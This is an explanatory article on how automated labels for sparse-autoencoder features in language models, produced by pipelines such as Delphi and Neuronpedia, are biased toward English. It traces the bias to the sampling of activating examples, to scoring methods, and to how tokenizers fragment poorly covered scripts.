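# Why explanations of language-model features favour well-resourced languages, and what they miss

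## How a feature inside a language model gets a written explanation

Automated interpretability uses one language model to write explanations of what goes on inside another. Researchers rely on it because a large model has far more internal parts than people could inspect by hand. The explanations, or labels, are usually a few English words long. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, quotes "Olympic athletes" and "diseases and conditions" from a public directory. An auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to fraud or violence can search such a directory and watch the parts whose labels match.

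To label a feature, researchers search a sample of text for passages on which the feature is active, and a second model describes what those passages have in common. English has by far the largest share of the web text available for these samples, and many languages barely appear in it. A label can therefore describe the passages accurately but still be misleading about how the feature behaves in a language that the sample hardly contained.

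### From tokens to features

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or, for some characters, single bytes. The language model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers (62 in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that Karne studied). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given token and layer are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

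Automatic labelling began with single neurons, the small units whose outputs make up a layer's computation. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 passages on which a neuron of the older model GPT-2 was active and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on further text from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. OpenAI released explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2, and described the explanations as imperfect. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all text fitting the description and on no other text. They found high error rates even among those given the highest confidence.

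Part of the trouble lies in the neurons. Most of them are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron fires in quite unrelated contexts, and no short phrase covers them all. Many researchers now think that models store concepts as directions in activation space, each a weighted combination of many neurons. A feature is one such direction, and the usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. It has two halves:

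encoder: f = σ(E x + b)

decoder: x̂ = D f + c

Here x is the activation vector at one token, and f is a much longer list with one number per feature. E and D are tables of weights and b and c are offsets, all learned by the SAE, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The function σ sets most of the list to zero. In the JumpReLU design, which Karne used, σ keeps values above a threshold learned separately for each feature and sets values below it to zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its number in f is above zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that fired, each multiplied by its number in f.

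Training pulls x̂ towards x while keeping the number of active features small. Without that limit, the SAE could rebuild x from any combination of features, and each feature might mix unrelated patterns as much as neurons do. When only a few features can fire on each token, the SAE rebuilds x more accurately if each one represents something that recurs. The SAEs in Karne's main tests had 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 fired on a typical token. But nothing in the training objective requires a feature to match a human concept or to treat two languages alike.

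### The labelling pipeline

The method of Bills and colleagues was expensive to run on millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a cheaper open-source version, released as the library Delphi. It has become a common reference point for later work. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 using earlier methods.

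The pipeline begins by running text through the model under study. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a large open collection of training text, in chunks of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. If a feature never fires in the sample, the explainer has no examples to work from. In the larger of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with about 131,000 features, 15% of features on average never fired.

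For each remaining feature, the software picks 40 passages of 32 tokens each in which the feature activates. It can pick only the passages with the strongest activations or a mix of weak and strong ones, and this choice changes the label. The explainer, here Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, receives the passages with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed underneath. Under its prompt, it must briefly describe what the examples share and may leave out uninformative ones. This keeps labels tidy, but it may also let the explainer overlook a passage or two in a language it reads badly. The second effect is a guess based on the prompt's wording.

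Another language model then scores the label. Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier, so someone who has only the label should be able to tell text on which the feature fires from text on which it does not. The scorer takes this test in several forms, most often detection and fuzzing. In detection, the scorer sees the label, such as "heavy rain" for an invented feature, and a few shuffled passages, and answers yes or no to whether the feature should fire on each.

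| Passage | Does the feature fire? | Scorer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The downpour flooded the cellar. | yes | yes |
| She signed the lease on Monday. | no | no |
| Umbrellas sold out after the cloudburst. | yes | yes |
| A light drizzle fell on the harbour. | no | yes |
| The committee meets in March. | no | no |

The scorer gets four out of five answers right, a detection score of 0.8. It gets the drizzle passage wrong because the feature is more selective than the scorer inferred from "heavy rain".

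Fuzzing runs the same test on individual tokens. The scorer receives passages with some words marked, such as "The «downpour» flooded the cellar" and "Umbrellas «sold» out after the cloudburst", and predicts whether the feature fired on the marked words. The correct answer is yes for the first sentence and no for the second, because the feature fired on "cloudburst", not "sold".

Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind per feature. Typical labels scored about 0.75 on both tests, compared with 0.51 for a randomly assigned label, so they are informative but still leave a good deal of error. The tests can disagree. The label of one Gemma feature described verbs that tie a subject to further details, often in formal prose. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because a scorer shown a marked "is" could easily confirm it, but only 0.43 on detection, because the description is vague enough to fit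 almost any passage. When people rated 81 labels by hand, their ratings agreed best with fuzzing (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.59 for detection).

Both scores test a label only on passages from the same sample as those used to write it, which is a weakness for rare languages. The passages on which the feature does not fire are picked at random, and Paulo and colleagues point out that random picks are often too easy. If none of them contains the word "downpour", the test cannot show whether the feature responds to the word everywhere or only in certain contexts. By the same reasoning, the test cannot show how the feature responds to a language missing from the sample.

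### Where the labels end up

Finished labels go into a directory such as Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open-source platform and a public database of features, activations and explanations. Users can search 50 million features and similar vectors by the meaning of their labels or by running their own text through a model. A feature's page typically shows its label, the passages that activate it most strongly, how often it activates, and which output tokens it makes more or less likely. One feature, labelled "documentation links and related topics", is active on 0.006% of tokens. It makes "Introduction" and "Installation" more likely, but also 概念, Chinese for "concept", so it affects output in more than one language even though its label is in English.

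Not all directories follow the Delphi method. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page describes a method that shows the explainer 24 tokens around the point where a feature fires most strongly, plus the ten output tokens the feature most promotes. The recent results on that page, all for transcoders (close relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation), vary in quality. The label "through" fits well with its Chinese fragment, which contains 藉此, roughly "by this means". The label "Garnishes or decorations" appears with a Russian fragment about starting with the old, lower ones, which doesn't mention garnishes, although other passages may have justified the label. In one entry, the explainer, a small Gemini model, left long stretches of its own reasoning where the label should be. Neuronpedia's developers acknowledge on the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, that automatic labelling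 often fails to describe a feature accurately.

People still use these labels for safety work. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplies sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its announcement shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails activating on phrases such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam". Neuronpedia hosts the collection and generates the labels (Neuronpedia, *Gemma Scope 2*). The highlighted phrases are in English, so an auditor cannot tell from them whether the feature would activate on a scam in Khmer.

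### How much of the web is in which language

A low-resource language is one with little text for models to train on, though researchers have no agreed cut-off. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a test of language proficiency, sorted 30 languages into three tiers by combining their share of web pages with ratings of their digital and institutional support. The boundaries between tiers are a matter of judgement. Khmer, with 0.009% of pages, is in the middle tier, while Kyrgyz, with 0.013%, is in the bottom one. A widely spoken language can also have little text online. Tagalog has around 80 million speakers but only 0.010% of pages, because so much of the Philippine web is in English. Other languages have plenty of text but lack other resources. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) makes this case for Persian, which has about 0.7% of pages but too little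 of the human-annotated data that many language tools need.

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Ge'ez. Different languages can share a script, as Russian and Kyrgyz share Cyrillic, and one language can use more than one. Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin, and software can convert one into the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) describes the two as about equally common in everyday life, whereas Karne cites a 2016 estimate from the Serbian internet domain registry of roughly 70% Latin to 30% Cyrillic. The registry's figure is old, but it is probably the better guide to training data, since most of that data comes from the web.

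The page shares come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large part of the public web and gives the archives away. Researchers use its language counts as a proxy for the contents of training data, which companies rarely publish.

| Language | Script | Share of pages | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 41.06% | Burkert and colleagues |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 6–7% | Karne |
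| Arabic | Arabic | 0.65% | Burkert and colleagues |
| Serbian | Cyrillic and Latin | 0.2–0.27% | Karne |
| Khmer | Khmer | 0.009% | Burkert and colleagues |
| Tigrinya | Ge'ez | 0.001% | Burkert and colleagues |

Karne, citing Common Crawl's statistics, puts English at roughly 40–45% of pages in recent crawls. The 41.06% in the table is near the low end of that range, as is the 40.58% that *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* gives for a July 2026 crawl. The Russian and Serbian figures come only from Karne. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English.

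These numbers are approximate, despite their decimal places. Common Crawl runs a language detector over HTML pages and records the main language of each, so a long page counts the same as a short one. Burkert and colleagues think the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Even if the undercount is large, the gap between these languages and English would still be very large. If a sample of ten million tokens followed the page shares exactly, it would contain about four million tokens of English and about 100 of Tigrinya. That is enough Tigrinya for three of the 32-token passages that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer, and those three would have to cover all the features in the model.

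Serbian would be better represented, with about 20,000 tokens, but a given feature might still fire on none of them. If that happened to the invented "heavy rain" feature, its label and its score of 0.8 would be the same whether or not it fires on the Serbian sentence "Pljusak je poplavio podrum" ("The downpour flooded the cellar") or its Cyrillic form, "Пљусак је поплавио подрум". A label drawn from such a sample may therefore describe only the feature's behaviour on common text.

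## How the choice of text tilts explanations toward English

When little of the available text is in a language, the shortage can distort a label at four points. The SAE may have been trained on too little of the language to learn features that suit it. The sample that researchers search for activating examples may contain few passages in it. The rule for picking examples may skip those few passages. The scorer may test the label on so little of the language that a misleading label still scores well. Fixing one of these problems leaves the others in place. For example, an SAE trained on balanced text would still get labels about English if researchers searched only English text for examples.

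### The text that trains the SAE

Training reduces the SAE's average error over all the tokens in its training text. If 0.25% of those tokens are Serbian, Serbian accounts for roughly 0.25% of that error. The SAE also has a fixed number of features, so a feature that helps only with Serbian competes with features that help with far more text. This is an inference from the training objective, and the size of the effect would have to be measured.

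Groups that release SAEs differ in how much they disclose about their training text. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used SlimPajama, a public corpus that includes web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and kept the proportions of its parts. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, for its suite on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Google trained its first suite, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), on the kind of text it used to train the original Gemma models. Alibaba's Qwen Team likewise used in-house pretraining data for *Qwen-Scope* (2026).

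| SAE suite | Models | Training text | Language mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama | Measurable, as the corpus is public |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | FineWeb-Edu | Measurable, as the corpus is public |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining text (proprietary) | Predominantly English, with no shares given |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining text (proprietary), plus chat data for the chat versions | No shares in the account of the training data |
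| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | In-house pretraining data (proprietary) | No shares in the account of the training data |

Proprietary text has an advantage if it is the same mix the model was trained on, because the SAE then gets each language in about the same proportion as the model did. A public corpus may match that mix less closely, and one chosen for its educational value could easily have fewer languages than a multilingual model like Qwen3 was trained on. But outsiders can count the languages in a public corpus, which they can't do with Google's or Alibaba's data.

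Lieberum and colleagues tested SAEs on different parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. They replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual dataset of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the SAEs did poorly on Europarl because their training text was predominantly English.

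That may well be right, but the test can't separate the effect of language from the effect of subject matter. Europarl consists of parliamentary speech, which differs from ordinary web text even in English, and the published comparison treats it as a single block. Its languages are also European, and most have far more text online than Khmer or Tigrinya. The result could therefore understate how badly the same SAEs handle those two.

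The amount of text matters as well as the mix. Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest SAEs on four billion tokens each. If that text had followed Common Crawl's page shares, it would have included about ten million tokens of Serbian and 40,000 of Tigrinya. Paulo and colleagues searched for activating examples in a sample of ten million tokens across all languages, about as much text as the Serbian alone. So an SAE could plausibly be trained on enough Serbian to learn features that work in it, while the explainer that labels those features is given almost none.

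### The text searched for examples

Paulo and colleagues found that the choice of corpus strongly affected which features they could label. When they searched a version of the Pile without copyrighted material instead of RedPajama-v2, the share of features in the larger Gemma 2 9B SAE that never fired fell from 15% to 1%, and the share that fired no more than about 200 times fell from 30% to 15%. Part of the difference came from cutting the text into short chunks. With chunks of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, 5% of features never fired in RedPajama-v2, rather than 15%.

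The labels scored about the same on either corpus, with a median detection score of 0.74 for RedPajama-v2 and 0.76 for the Pile. Even with similar scores, a feature could get different labels from the two corpora, each fitting its own corpus well.

Researchers had noticed this problem before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the same unit in BERT, an earlier Google language model, could appear to represent different things in different corpora. They recommended testing an interpretation on more than one dataset. For a multilingual model, those datasets would have to cover more than one language, since two corpora dominated by English would probably lead to similar interpretations for English and reveal little about Serbian.

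### How many Serbian examples an explainer would see

Consider the invented "heavy rain" feature again, and suppose it ignores language completely. It fires on Serbian passages about heavy rain as reliably and as strongly as on English ones. Suppose also that 0.25% of the passages in the sample are Serbian, which is within the range that Karne gives for Serbian's share of web pages, and that rain comes up equally often in both languages. Then 0.25% of the passages on which the feature fires are Serbian. If the software draws 40 of them at random:

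expected number of Serbian examples = 40 × 0.0025 = 0.1

chance of no Serbian example = (1 − 0.0025)^40 ≈ 0.90

About nine times out of ten, then, the explainer would see no Serbian at all. Fewer than one feature in 200 would have two or more Serbian examples. The same calculation for other languages, using the page shares given earlier and 6.5% for Russian, gives these figures:

| Language | Share of passages | Expected examples out of 40 | Chance of none |
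|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 16.4 | Practically zero |
| Russian | 6.5% | 2.6 | 7% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.26 | 77% |
| Serbian | 0.25% | 0.1 | 90% |
| Khmer | 0.009% | 0.004 | 99.6% |
| Tigrinya | 0.001% | 0.0004 | 99.96% |

The weakest assumption is that each language's share of the sample matches its share of web pages. Corpus builders filter their text, and a corpus restricted to a few large languages would contain almost no Serbian, so the true chance of seeing none would be close to 100%. A deliberately multilingual corpus would make Serbian examples more likely. The calculation also treats the 40 draws as independent. In practice, several passages may come from the same document, which would tend to concentrate Serbian examples in fewer features and leave even more features with none.

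Showing the explainer more random examples only slowly raises the chance that one is in Serbian. With 60 examples, the chance of seeing no Serbian is still 86%, and it takes 277 to have an even chance of including any. Paulo and colleagues tried 10, 20, 40 and 60 examples per feature and got median detection scores of 0.71, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.73, so someone trying to raise the score would have no reason to go beyond 40.

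### Picking the strongest activations

Many labelling systems use the passages on which a feature fires most strongly as examples, rather than a random sample. The deployed labels that Karne tested were made this way. If a feature fires even slightly more strongly in English, this selection makes Serbian examples rarer still.

Suppose the rain feature fires on 4,000 passages in the sample, ten of them Serbian, and the software keeps the strongest 40, or 1%. Suppose also that activation strengths follow a bell curve with the same spread in each language, but that the Serbian average is half a standard deviation lower. An English passage then has about a 1 in 100 chance of being kept, and a Serbian passage about a 1 in 420 chance. The lower average reduces the expected number of Serbian examples from 0.1 to about 0.02 and raises the chance of having none from 90% to about 98%. The two curves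 overlap so heavily that most people comparing individual passages would hardly notice a difference, but the relative difference between the languages is largest among the strongest activations, which are the ones the software keeps.

The gap of half a standard deviation is hypothetical. Karne found that features more often fail to fire on Serbian than on English, which would be consistent with weaker activations in Serbian, but recorded only whether each feature fired, not how strongly. Some features could fire more strongly on Serbian, and the rule would then favour Serbian.

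A common alternative is to sort the passages by activation strength, divide them into equal groups and take the same number from each. This removes the penalty for weak activations, but the expected number of Serbian examples still doesn't exceed 0.1. Because each group contributes in proportion to its size, Serbian only returns to its share of the sample, which was too small to begin with.

Paulo and colleagues compared the three rules on more than 500 features. They tested every label on ten passages from each tenth of the range of activation strengths. Besides detection and fuzzing, they used an embedding score, for which a small model turns the label and each passage into vectors and measures how similar they are. On all three tests, a score of about 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The table gives median scores.

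| How the examples were picked | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equally from each strength group | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Label from another feature (baseline) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Using only the strongest examples lowers the fuzzing score by three or four points and the detection score by two, and raises the embedding score a little. These differences are small, but they average over two opposing effects. Labels written from the strongest examples tend to be short and specific. They are better at ruling out passages where the feature doesn't fire, but worse at recognising passages where it fires weakly.

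For one feature in the study, the explainer described only the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, when it was given the strongest examples. Given a wider sample, it also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character, and the label's detection score was 0.93 instead of 0.74. For another feature, the wider sample led to a worse label. The explainer found only a vague pattern of prepositions and articles, and the label scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Given the strongest examples, it identified descriptions of food and leftovers, and the label scored 0.89.

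Serbian passages present the same problem as the "Buffy" passages but are much rarer. The word "Buffy" got into the label because a wider draw happened to include it. Serbian makes up only 0.25% of the sample, so a wider draw would usually still contain none. The better sampling rule would therefore fix the label's account of "Buffy" but barely reduce the language problem.

### Why a misleading label can still score well

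The test passages come from the same sample as the examples, so they also include little Serbian text. Suppose 0.25% of the test passages are Serbian, and the label leads the scorer to the wrong answer on every one. Its accuracy would be, on average, only a quarter of a percentage point lower than that of a label that was right on all of them. A score of 0.75 would fall to 0.7475.

Nobody could see a loss that small in one feature's score. A test of 200 passages (100 of each kind, as Paulo and colleagues used) would contain no Serbian about 61% of the time, and the loss would then be zero. Each Serbian passage that did appear would lower the score by half a point if it was judged wrongly. For a label with a true accuracy of 0.75, the random choice of 200 passages typically moves the score by about three points in either direction. Averaging over thousands of features would shrink this random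 variation, but the quarter-point loss would still look like any other small error unless someone sorted the results by language.

Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes the label fails on Serbian passages of every kind. An auditor would worry more about a feature that is labelled "heavy rain" but doesn't fire on Serbian passages about heavy rain. Those passages belong to the group on which the feature is inactive, and the test samples that group at random from the whole corpus, most of which has nothing to do with rain. If one passage in 1,000 is about heavy rain and 0.25% of those are Serbian, a random draw of 100 would include a Serbian rain passage for roughly one feature in 4,000. For the others, the score would be the same whether or not the feature worked in Serbian.

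Paulo and colleagues suggest making the test harder by drawing the inactive passages from text on which a closely related feature fires. For the rain feature, these might include passages about drizzle or snow. This would better test the label's precision in English, but the passages would still come from the same sample, and few of them would be Serbian.

Google DeepMind used a test much like detection to evaluate features in Gemma Scope 2. Unless noted otherwise, the evaluation passages came from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text, so a rare language would again have little weight. Features that fired less often tended to score slightly higher. That is encouraging for rare features in general, but the published scores don't separate features that are rare because of their language from those that are rare because of their topic.

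### How often labels fail in general

Some labels fail for reasons unrelated to language. In a project from the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne used Delphi to label the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and checked the labels by hand. They judged that 19 (38%) had failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text before the feature fired, even though the words the feature made the model produce next explained it better. Three were unclear or far too long. Two were factually wrong, including one that described short substrings although the feature fired on tokens ending in "u".

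The 38% figure is rough because it comes from 50 features in one layer of a small model and counts labels that were correct but badly written as failures. The project collected activations from 30 million tokens of MiniPile, a small version of the Pile. Its write-up mentions no multilingual test, so a label that worked only in English could have passed.

The second half of the project may matter more for rare languages. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced interpretability researchers to write labels by hand. The researchers used Neuronpedia to test their own prompts and to change the model's behaviour by turning features up or down. On 27 features, their labels averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label, "so far", scored 97.5%, while the researchers' label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue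 that careful labels lose points because their qualifications confuse the scoring model.

Paulo and colleagues got a different result. Human labels for 100 features scored about the same as labels from Llama 3.1 70B, with both at 0.74 on detection. The two groups of human labellers may have had different aims, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's researchers set out to cover edge cases and effects on the model's output. If that explains the gap, there is less reason to hope that labels will come to mention their own limits. A label such as "heavy rain, mainly in English and Russian" would be more useful to an auditor than "heavy rain", but on a test with almost no Serbian text, the extra words could hardly raise the label's score and might lower it.

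Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied label failures on a larger scale. They built a visual tool for sorting features into those with good labels and several kinds of failure. Three interpretability experts, working separately, used it on all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B, with three labels for each feature from different language models. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of features ended up as well explained. Another 43% to 46% ended up as noisy, the most common failure, which means they fired on such a jumble of passages that no short description would fit.

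These percentages depend heavily on automated classification. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about 100 features (88, 85 and 106), and a simple classifier used those judgments to categorise the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, and the experts' own judgments matched it much better than the classifier's did. So "about half" is a reasonable summary of what the experts found, but the exact range is not very reliable.

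The reference set also shows how much scores can mislead. When Kim and colleagues sorted the features using only score thresholds and no human judgment, 58% of the noisy features passed as well explained. The scores came from detection, fuzzing and embedding tests like those Paulo and colleagues developed. If more than half of the features with no clear pattern can pass, a feature with a clear pattern in English and a gap in Serbian should pass easily.

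One pair of features shows a similar gap. The first fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second fired on "state". An expert who compared them noticed that the first seemed to cover every word with that beginning except "state". Each label fitted its own feature's examples, and the exception became visible only in the comparison. A missing language would be harder to find, because there may be no neighbouring feature that fires on the missing passages, and the person checking might not be able to read them. Kim and colleagues describe no multilingual test either.

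### Whether the explainer can read what it is shown

Even a balanced set of examples would be of limited use if the explainer couldn't understand them. Larger explainers write better labels. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, the median detection score rose from 0.70 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.74 with the 70B version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.75. But these scores come from the usual sample and aren't broken down by language, so an explainer that read perfect English but no Khmer would score almost as well as one that read both.

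Karne compared labels from two explainers, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Gemini Flash Lite, and found almost the same pattern of failures on Serbian with both, so a weak explainer was probably not the main cause. The comparison doesn't show how well either model reads Serbian, because both wrote their labels from a feature's strongest examples, and if those were in English, neither model had any Serbian to read. A direct test would give the explainer the same examples twice, once in English and once in translation, and compare the two labels.

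## How tokenizers split text in poorly covered scripts

Even if a sample contained plenty of Telugu, tokenizers would often split it differently from English. Common English words are usually single tokens, but many tokenizers split a Telugu word into several tokens, some of them smaller than a letter. Features activate on tokens, so the splitting affects how much text fits into an activating example and which part of it the software marks for the explainer.

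### Byte-pair encoding

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text. The procedure starts with small units such as letters, finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often, and adds the pair to the vocabulary as a new token. It repeats this on the merged text until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, work through the text "she_shakes_shoes", with underscores for spaces:

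| Step | Merge | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | s h e _ s h a k e s _ s h o e s | 16 |
| 1 | s + h | sh e _ sh a k e s _ sh o e s | 13 |
| 2 | _ + sh | sh e _sh a k e s _sh o e s | 11 |
| 3 | e + s | sh e _sh a k es _sh o es | 9 |

The letters "s" and "h" appear next to each other three times, so they merge first. After the third merge, every remaining pair occurs only once and the procedure stops.

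The software tokenizes new text by applying the same merges in the same order. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens early, while the letters of a rare script may never occur often enough to merge.

### Characters without a token of their own

A vocabulary that started from characters would need more than 130,000 entries to cover every writing system. GPT-2's vocabulary started from the 256 possible bytes, the small numbers in which computers store text. It can represent any text, because every character is a sequence of bytes. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes starting from bytes as the standard approach in later models.

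UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses more bytes for some characters than for others. An English letter takes one byte, most Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew letters take two, and Chinese, Devanagari, Thai, Telugu and Burmese characters take three. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) calls this number the encoding floor, the number of units a character needs when no merge covers it. The Serbian sentence about the flooded cellar starts at 26 bytes in Latin letters and 47 in Cyrillic. Merges can take a common script well below its floor. For example, many vocabularies have single tokens for whole Chinese words, even though each character starts at three bytes.

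Where merges are missing, the model reads one character as two or more byte pieces. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, give an example from Shan, a language of Myanmar. GPT-4's tokenizer turns the English word "you" into one token and a Shan word for "you" into nine. The Shan word consists of a consonant and three attached signs. Petrov and colleagues list the token numbers, and the bytes follow from those (in hexadecimal notation, where E1 means 225):

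| Part of the word | Bytes | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant | E1 80 99 | E1 80, 99 |
| First sign | E1 82 82 | E1, 82, 82 |
| Second sign | E1 80 BA | E1 80, BA |
| Third sign | E1 80 B8 | E1 80, B8 |

None of the nine tokens is a complete character. The piece E1 80 begins 64 characters of the Burmese script, and the piece 82 can occur in characters from dozens of scripts.

Some tokenizers never produce a token like E1 80, the first two bytes of a three-byte character. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) distinguishes byte-level tokenizers, in which a token can be any run of bytes, from byte-fallback tokenizers, in which every token is either made of whole characters or a single byte. A byte-fallback tokenizer always splits a three-byte character missing from its vocabulary into three tokens. Byte-level vocabularies keep fragments that later merges have made largely redundant, and *Fishing for Magikarp*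 (2024) found such fragments among the tokens that hardly appeared in models' training data.

### How many tokens the same text takes

An example sentence in the Tom's Hardware article *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages* took 17 tokens in English and about 11 times as many in Burmese. Petrov and colleagues measured such gaps on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with human translations into 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Portuguese needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as English, Arabic about 3 times as many and Shan about 15 times as many. Ahia and colleagues found that languages with their own script, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens as languages in Latin script.

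Unequal training text is an obvious cause of differences in token counts between scripts, so Ahia and colleagues trained new tokenizers on the same content in many scripts, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. The counts still differed, even with the larger vocabularies. Balanced text would therefore help, but it wouldn't eliminate the differences.

Vocabularies have grown a good deal since then. OpenAI's *Hello GPT-4o* shows a short greeting under the company's old and new tokenizers. The Gujarati version has 16 words, which took 145 tokens before the change and 33 after it, or roughly nine per word and then two. The Telugu version went from 159 tokens to 45. Churchill and Skiena compared ten tokenizers on FLORES-200, including these four:

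| | GPT-2 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,256 | 100,256 | 127,040 | 199,998 |
| Three-byte characters it covers | 195 | 1,056 | 3,639 | 4,561 |
| Chinese, relative to English | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Hindi, relative to English | 7.51 | 4.83 | 2.56 | 1.59 |
| Telugu, relative to English | 13.18 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 1.96 |
| Shan, relative to English | 19.09 | 15.33 | 15.13 | 8.10 |

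Llama 3's vocabulary covers more than three times as many three-byte characters as GPT-4's, but Telugu is tokenized no more efficiently. The additions evidently went to other scripts, since tokenization improved for both Chinese and Hindi. Llama Scope's SAEs cover Llama 3.1, which has the same tokenizer, and Paulo and colleagues used that model as their explainer. If they had shown it Telugu passages, it would have received them in fragments too.

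Measurements from 2026 show that progress has been uneven. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, ran nine tokenizers on 25 combinations of Indian language and script. GPT-4o's tokenizer needs 1.94 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English, 5.01 times as many for Odia and 13.72 times as many for Santali in its Ol Chiki script. GPT-4's tokenizer had needed 12.76 times as many for Santali, so the ratio rose slightly even though the vocabulary had doubled. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, counted tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Amharic needed about 10 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer and 6.8 times as many with GPT-4o's. Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has built its own tokenizer, and Câmara founded a language-model company, but anyone can repeat the counts because the tokenizers they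 measured are public.

The choice of text can change the result considerably. Câmara got a ratio of 3.56 for Vietnamese on GPT-4o's tokenizer, while Churchill and Skiena got 1.50. Unicode can store a Vietnamese accent as part of its letter or as a separate character, and the ratios might differ because the two texts stored accents differently.

A tokenizer's vocabulary size matters less than how its tokens are divided among languages. Sarvam-1, an Indian model with a vocabulary of only 68,096 tokens, needs 1.16 times as many tokens for Telugu as for English but 7.41 times as many for Urdu, which uses Arabic script. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from seven tokenizers released between 2019 and 2025. In Hindi, the average token covers 9.3 bytes, or about three characters, with Gemma 3's tokenizer, but only 1.7 bytes, less than one character, with GPT-2's.

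When a tokenizer's vocabulary has a fixed size, giving one language more tokens leaves fewer for others. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, tested this by retraining their tokenizer with three times as much text from the 44 languages on which it still did worse than GPT-4o's. The retrained tokenizer overtook GPT-4o's on 33 more languages, fell behind on eight where it had been ahead, and became less efficient on English and the typical Indian language.

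Developers also reuse tokenizers in new models. OpenAI's software assigns GPT-5 the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, and Arimbur and colleagues found the same vocabulary in DeepSeek's V4 models as in V3. Poor coverage of a script can therefore persist through several generations of models.

A high token count doesn't prove that a model understands a language badly. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), the lowest-scoring model had the tokenizer that split words least. The tokenizers differed little, though, averaging between 2.72 and 3.00 tokens per word, so the result is weak evidence about a language as badly fragmented as Telugu.

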